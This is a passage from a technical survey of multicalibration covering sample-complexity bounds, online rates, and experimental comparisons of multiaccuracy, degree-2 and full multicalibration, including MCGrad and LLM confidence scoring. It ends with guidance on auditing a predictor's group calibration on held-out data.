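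Some differences between exponents are only a change of units. One can raise the absolute bias at each prediction value to the pth power before averaging. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that an error of ε on this scale takes about 1/ε^(3/p) examples for p between 1 and 2. The exponent is therefore 3 when p = 1 and 1.5 when p = 2. A bias of 0.05 at every prediction value is an error of 0.05 on the first scale and 0.0025 on the second, so the formula gives 8,000 in both cases.

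The number of examples needed for calibrated multiaccuracy also depends on the error measure. The same paper reports that Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani proved in 2025 that a deterministic predictor needs at least on the order of 1/ε^2.5 examples if its overall calibration error is measured as an ECE, and that 1/ε³ are enough. At ε = 0.05 the lower figure is about 1,800, against 400 for degree k. Calibration alone would need only 1/ε², because predicting the average outcome for everyone achieves it, so the extra examples come from combining calibration with multiaccuracy. If we require only threshold calibration, the combination also becomes a finite list of tests and takes about 1/ε² examples.

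### More than two outcomes

With l possible outcomes, the 2022 bound for degree k is proportional to l, while the bound for full multicalibration has an exponent of 4(l + 1). Dwork and colleagues improved both bounds in 2023. For degree k, their multiplicative update rule replaces the factor l with log l, though tests of one outcome at a time need neither factor. This bound still scales with the tolerance as 1/ε⁴.

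The number of labelled examples needed for full multicalibration fell from roughly log|C| · (l/ε)^(4l) to log|C| + (1/ε)^l, ignoring smaller factors. With ten outcomes (l = 10) and ε = 0.1, the large terms are 10⁸⁰ and 10¹⁰. Even 10¹⁰ labelled examples are too many to collect for most purposes.

Noarov and Roth's theorem covers predicting a single number. The randomised half of the argument should extend to l outcomes. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could make every test zero by predicting them, and by the minimax theorem a forecaster who may randomise can do as well without knowing them. That would give about (log|C| + k log l)/ε² examples for degree k. Replacing the random choices with fixed ones for several outcomes would need a separate proof.

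Lower bounds suggest that full calibration does need this many examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* cites results by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum on improving a given predictor without raising its squared error. For that task, calibrating the whole list of probabilities takes a number of examples exponential in l, and so does the full smooth version. The evidence that low degrees need fewer examples is therefore much stronger with many outcomes than with two.

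A similar exponent appears when each prediction contains several numbers describing a real-valued outcome. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study properties that build on one another, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's hospital stay, where skewness reflects the occasional very long stay. They prove that about 1/ε^(d+2) examples are necessary and sufficient for d such properties, provided the number of groups is at least a power of log(1/ε) and at most a power of 1/ε. The three hospital predictions therefore need about 1/ε⁵ examples, or 3.2 million at ε = 0.05 before constants. Predicting a quantile and the average loss beyond it needs about 1/ε⁴.

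The exponent reflects the number of cells. A grid with spacing ε in d dimensions has about 1/ε^d cells. An ECE over them amounts to a list of tests, and the logarithm of the number of tests is also about 1/ε^d. The precision of each test contributes the other factor of 1/ε². Lu and colleagues credit earlier work with the same exponent for d-dimensional means, so letting one property depend on another does not raise it. If the bound for means also holds for class labels, where l − 1 of the probabilities can vary freely, the exponent for ten classes would be 11.

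### Predicting people one at a time

In the online version of the problem, a forecaster has to predict each outcome before seeing it, and an opponent may choose the features and outcomes to make this as hard as possible. Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth showed in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) that the best possible average ECE over groups after T rounds is about 1/T^(1/3). For a finite list of tests, Noarov and Roth's online method reaches an error of about √(log|A|/T), so degree k has the faster rate here too. After a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error would be 0.01 at the first rate and 0.001 at the second. Calibration without groups is also harder online, because a forecaster who doesn't know the average outcome in advance cannot simply predict it. No method achieves an error of 1/√T against every opponent, although a 2025 algorithm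 does better than 1/T^(1/3).

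## What experiments show about multiaccuracy, degree 2 and full multicalibration

The sample bounds suggest that, with a fixed amount of data, degree 2 could beat full multicalibration in practice. Only one published experiment seems to compare the two directly. It was a proof of concept in Gopalan and colleagues' 2022 paper, and degree 2 did better. Later experiments mostly compare full multicalibration with no correction.

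### The direct comparison

Measuring overconfidence requires knowing the true probabilities, so Gopalan and colleagues constructed a population with known probabilities. They trained a neural network on UCI Adult, a standard census dataset, and treated its predictions as the true probabilities, f*. They used a second model to generate realistic features, then drew labels at random according to f*. The learning algorithms received only the features and labels.

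The starting predictor was a three-layer neural network trained on a separate sample. The boosting loop then corrected it for multiaccuracy, degree 2 or full multicalibration. The groups were soft ones, each defined by a linear function of the features that a sigmoid squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The experiment used five randomly drawn datasets and two measures:

- Multiaccuracy error is the largest value over the groups of E[c(f − f*)] − E[(1 − c)(f − f*)], the error inside a group minus the error outside it.
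- Excess variance is the largest value of μ_c · (Var_c(f) − Var_c(f*)). In the lender's group, where everyone has the same chance of repaying, this is 0.2 × (0.04 − 0) = 0.008.

All three corrections lowered the multiaccuracy error on the training data. On test data, multiaccuracy and degree 2 kept this error low, but it rose quickly under full multicalibration as boosting continued. Multiaccuracy did not correct the network's initial overconfidence. Degree 2 removed much of the excess variance and kept it low, while full multicalibration reduced it at first but then overfitted.

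This evidence is weak because it comes from one dataset whose ground truth is itself a neural network, and the results appear mainly in a figure. Degree 2 also provably limits excess variance, and even a constant prediction would do well on that measure. The paper does not report calibration error within groups, where full multicalibration should have the advantage. It also notes that full multicalibration needs careful regularisation, such as early stopping, which later systems use.

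### Is ordinary training enough?

The largest study so far, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), tested whether correcting for full multicalibration improves on ordinary training. It did not test multiaccuracy or degree 2. The study ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and each group contained more than 0.5% of the data.

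The experiments used two multicalibration algorithms, the original by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a game-based one by Haghtalab and colleagues. They were compared with isotonic regression, which ignores groups and replaces each score with its value on a non-decreasing curve fitted to the outcomes. The main measure was a smoothed version of the ECE in the worst group. The table shows this measure for MEPS, an American survey of medical spending with about 11,000 records.

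| Base model | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

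Neither algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already well calibrated. The other three improved a lot, but the original algorithm's column has the same value for every base model, and its accuracy is also the same for each, 83.5%. This is probably because the best setting gave all the training data to the correction and none to the base model. An accuracy of 83.5% is barely higher than the 83% from answering "no" for everyone, since only about 17% of the people in the survey have the outcome, and it is lower than the uncorrected neural network's 86.4%.

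For models that were already well calibrated, the corrections lowered the worst-group error by at most 0.01 on three of the other tabular datasets and by 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage applications. They helped more on text and images, where they lowered the error in five cases out of six. The best result was for a tissue-image model, whose error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a toxic-comment detector, the original algorithm lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

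Ordinary training probably did well partly because a fitted logistic regression is already multiaccurate, on its training data, for the groups among its inputs. The study can't show whether a quadratic test would have added anything.

Later work also found that the gain depends on how well calibrated the model is to begin with. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested corrections that use only indirect or incomplete labels, on four tabular datasets and six kinds of model. Models trained on such labels were worse calibrated, and the corrections were especially useful for them.

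### Giving the correction the model's own prediction

Several recent systems fit a standard model to the remaining errors, with the current prediction among its inputs, instead of sorting predictions into intervals during training. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees with two splits, one on whether the prediction exceeds a threshold and one on membership in a listed group. The method therefore tests each group above and below each threshold, which amounts to full multicalibration.

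The method of Jin and colleagues can be checked by fitting the trees a second time. If the second fit would lower the squared error by at most ε, the share-weighted ECE is at most √ε in every group, apart from rounding. For example, a further reduction of at most 0.0001 guarantees a share-weighted ECE of at most 0.01. Jin and colleagues found that second fits reduced the error very little on their datasets, and that their method matched or beat older algorithms. They also reported that ordinary training often did not suffice, in contrast to the tabular results of Hansen and colleagues.

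*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest deployment, which is at Meta. The system uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Users specify features, such as age and country, instead of groups. A tree can split on age, then country, then the prediction, and so pick out a group and a score interval together. The system in effect applies the tests of full multicalibration to every group such trees can describe.

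One round of fitting makes E[h(x, f_old)(y − f_new)] close to zero for each tree h. The weight h(x, f_old) still depends on the old prediction, so MCGrad repeats the fit with the new prediction until the loss on validation data stops falling. This took 20 to 35 rounds on four of the large datasets. On six of eleven datasets, the multicalibration error was more than twice as high when MCGrad stopped after one round as when it ran all of them.

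The error measure comes from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025). For each group, it takes the largest error accumulated over any score interval and divides that error by its standard error. The final value is the largest of these ratios across groups. Chance alone gives about 1.6 for a single large group, whereas the uncorrected logistic regressions averaged 29. The table shows the average reduction over the eleven datasets.

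| Method | Groups generated from all features | Fewer than 15 groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Two-split trees, Jin and colleagues | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad has an advantage in the first column, because the other two multicalibration methods correct only for groups that the user lists. Its lead over the two-split trees nearly disappears in the second column, but it is much faster. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the two-split trees and 5,019 for the original algorithm.

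Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, but the two sets of results are closer than that suggests. On the two smallest datasets, MEPS and a credit dataset with 30,000 records, MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% and 4%. The 93% reduction came from a dataset with 3.2 million records, sixteen times as many as the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study.

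In live tests on production models, MCGrad significantly beat a simple two-parameter recalibration on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with 120 models, it lowered the log loss for 89% and the ECE for 86%, with a median change in ECE of −54%. The ECE rose by 7.6% or more for about a tenth of the models, which the engineers mostly traced to users' mistakes in setting up their training and test data. All these figures are for whole populations, so they show better predictions but not better calibration within groups.

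The benchmark also doesn't include a version of MCGrad with the prediction removed from the trees' inputs. That comparison matters most here, because such a version would aim only at multiaccuracy. Tax and colleagues did try MCGrad without repeated rounds, without rescaling and with weaker regularisation. Some of the gain must come from fitting trees to the errors of a linear model.

The overfitting seen in 2022 is still a problem. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the smallest update in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, but their experiments still needed early stopping on held-out data.

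### Confidence scores for language models

The best evidence on how much multiaccuracy alone can do comes from language models. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) predicted whether a model's answer to a question is correct. The starting score was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was true. They formed the groups by clustering similar questions or by using the model's own answers to yes/no questions about the prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics.

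The experiments tested five corrections on six question-answering datasets and four models, all small by current standards. The table averages the published results. The calibration error is the mean squared bias at each score, averaged over 16 subject areas.

| Correction | What it tests or fits | Squared error | Calibration error by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.337 | 0.091 |
| Linear scaling | Intercept and slope, everyone together | 0.215 | 0.027 |
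| Histogram binning | Score intervals, everyone together | 0.215 | 0.032 |
| Group regression | Average error in each group (multiaccuracy) | 0.213 | 0.027 |
| Grouped histogram binning | Score intervals in each group | 0.244 | 0.041 |
| Grouped linear binning | Scores above or below a threshold in each group | 0.212 | 0.023 |

The standard algorithm for full multicalibration, grouped histogram binning, did worse than every simpler correction. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Their improved version, grouped linear binning, performed best, but its squared error was only 0.0005 lower than that of multiaccuracy. The difference in calibration error was clearer, at 0.023 against 0.027. Linear scaling, which uses no groups, matched multiaccuracy by subject almost exactly, so the groups from yes/no questions seem to have added little to multiaccuracy.

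Of these systems, grouped linear binning comes closest to degree 2. When it finds a failing set, it fits an intercept and a slope in the log-odds of the score instead of adding a constant. If the set is a whole group, this is Cox's recalibration within that group. The improved version also uses larger sets and stops early, so the averages don't show how much the slope contributed.

### Degree 2 after 2022

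No later experiment or deployment appears to use degree 2 by name. For example, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), a study of data augmentation, applied corrections for multiaccuracy and for full multicalibration with ten intervals. The term still appears in theoretical work, where *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) uses degree-2 calibration to prove that its algorithm can need on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and 1/ε³ for full calibration.

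A degree-2 system would not be hard to build. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses methods that feed the prediction back into the model, and identifies which updates the fitted model must be able to express. For multiaccuracy, it must be able to express f + η·c(x), where c is a group function. For full multicalibration, it must also be able to restrict that update to one score interval, and the final predictions must be rounded. The paper does not consider degree 2, but there the model needs to express only the boosting loop's own updates, f + η·c(x) and f + η·c(x)·f.

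A linear regression can express the degree-2 updates if its inputs for each group are the group function c and its product with the prediction, c·f. With fifty groups, each round fits 100 coefficients, compared with 1,000 if each group had one for each of twenty prediction intervals. As with MCGrad, the fit has to be repeated. Running the regression on real data with and without the c·f inputs would measure how much degree 2 adds.

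### Auditing a predictor on held-out data

Checking for degree 2 is easier than training for it. The people in the audit sample must not have played any part in training or correcting the model. For each group, the auditor computes two averages over its members:

- the mean error, which is the average of y − f;
- the slope term, which is the average of (f − m)(y − f), where m is the group's mean prediction.

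The degree-2 test inside the group equals the slope term plus m times the mean error. Multiplying by the group's share of the population puts both tests on the scale of α. Dividing the slope term by the variance of f and adding 1 gives the slope of the regression of y on f.

The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the averaged quantity divided by the square root of the group's size. Suppose the lender's group of 200 applicants is an audit sample.

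| Quantity | Value | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Average of f(y − f) | −0.040 | 0.024 | −1.7 |
| Slope term | −0.040 | 0.007 | −5.8 |

The last two rows have the same value because the mean error is zero, but subtracting m removes most of the noise. An auditor who weighted by f without subtracting m would miss a failure that is clear in the slope term.

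Tax and colleagues instead calculate standard errors from the predictions, using f(1 − f) as the variance of each outcome. This gives a standard error of 0.032 for the mean error. Their method suits testing whether there is any evidence against the predictor, because it assumes that the predictions are right. The observed spread is better for estimating how large an error is.

With many groups, some will fail a test by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Fifty groups with two tests each make 100 tests, so a result has to exceed 3.5 standard errors instead of 2, which the lender's slope term still does. For the 63 million groups defined by four attributes, the threshold rises only to 6.3 standard errors, though the normal approximation behind it is unreliable that far into the tails, especially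 for small groups.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results are correlated. The auditor can instead resample the people many times, record the largest standardised gap between any group's resampled average and its original average each time, and use the 95th percentile of these gaps as the threshold. If there are too many groups to list, the auditor can split the sample, have a learner search one half for the worst group, and test only that group on the other half. The test is valid for the group the learner finds, but the learner may miss a worse one.

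A result below the threshold does not show that the predictor's error is within tolerance. With a threshold of 3.5 standard errors, the lender's group could have a mean error of up to 0.13 in either direction without being flagged. To certify a tolerance, a test must place the whole interval around the estimate inside it. Certifying a mean error within 0.05 would take at least 1,360 members of this group, and more if the estimate is not exactly zero.
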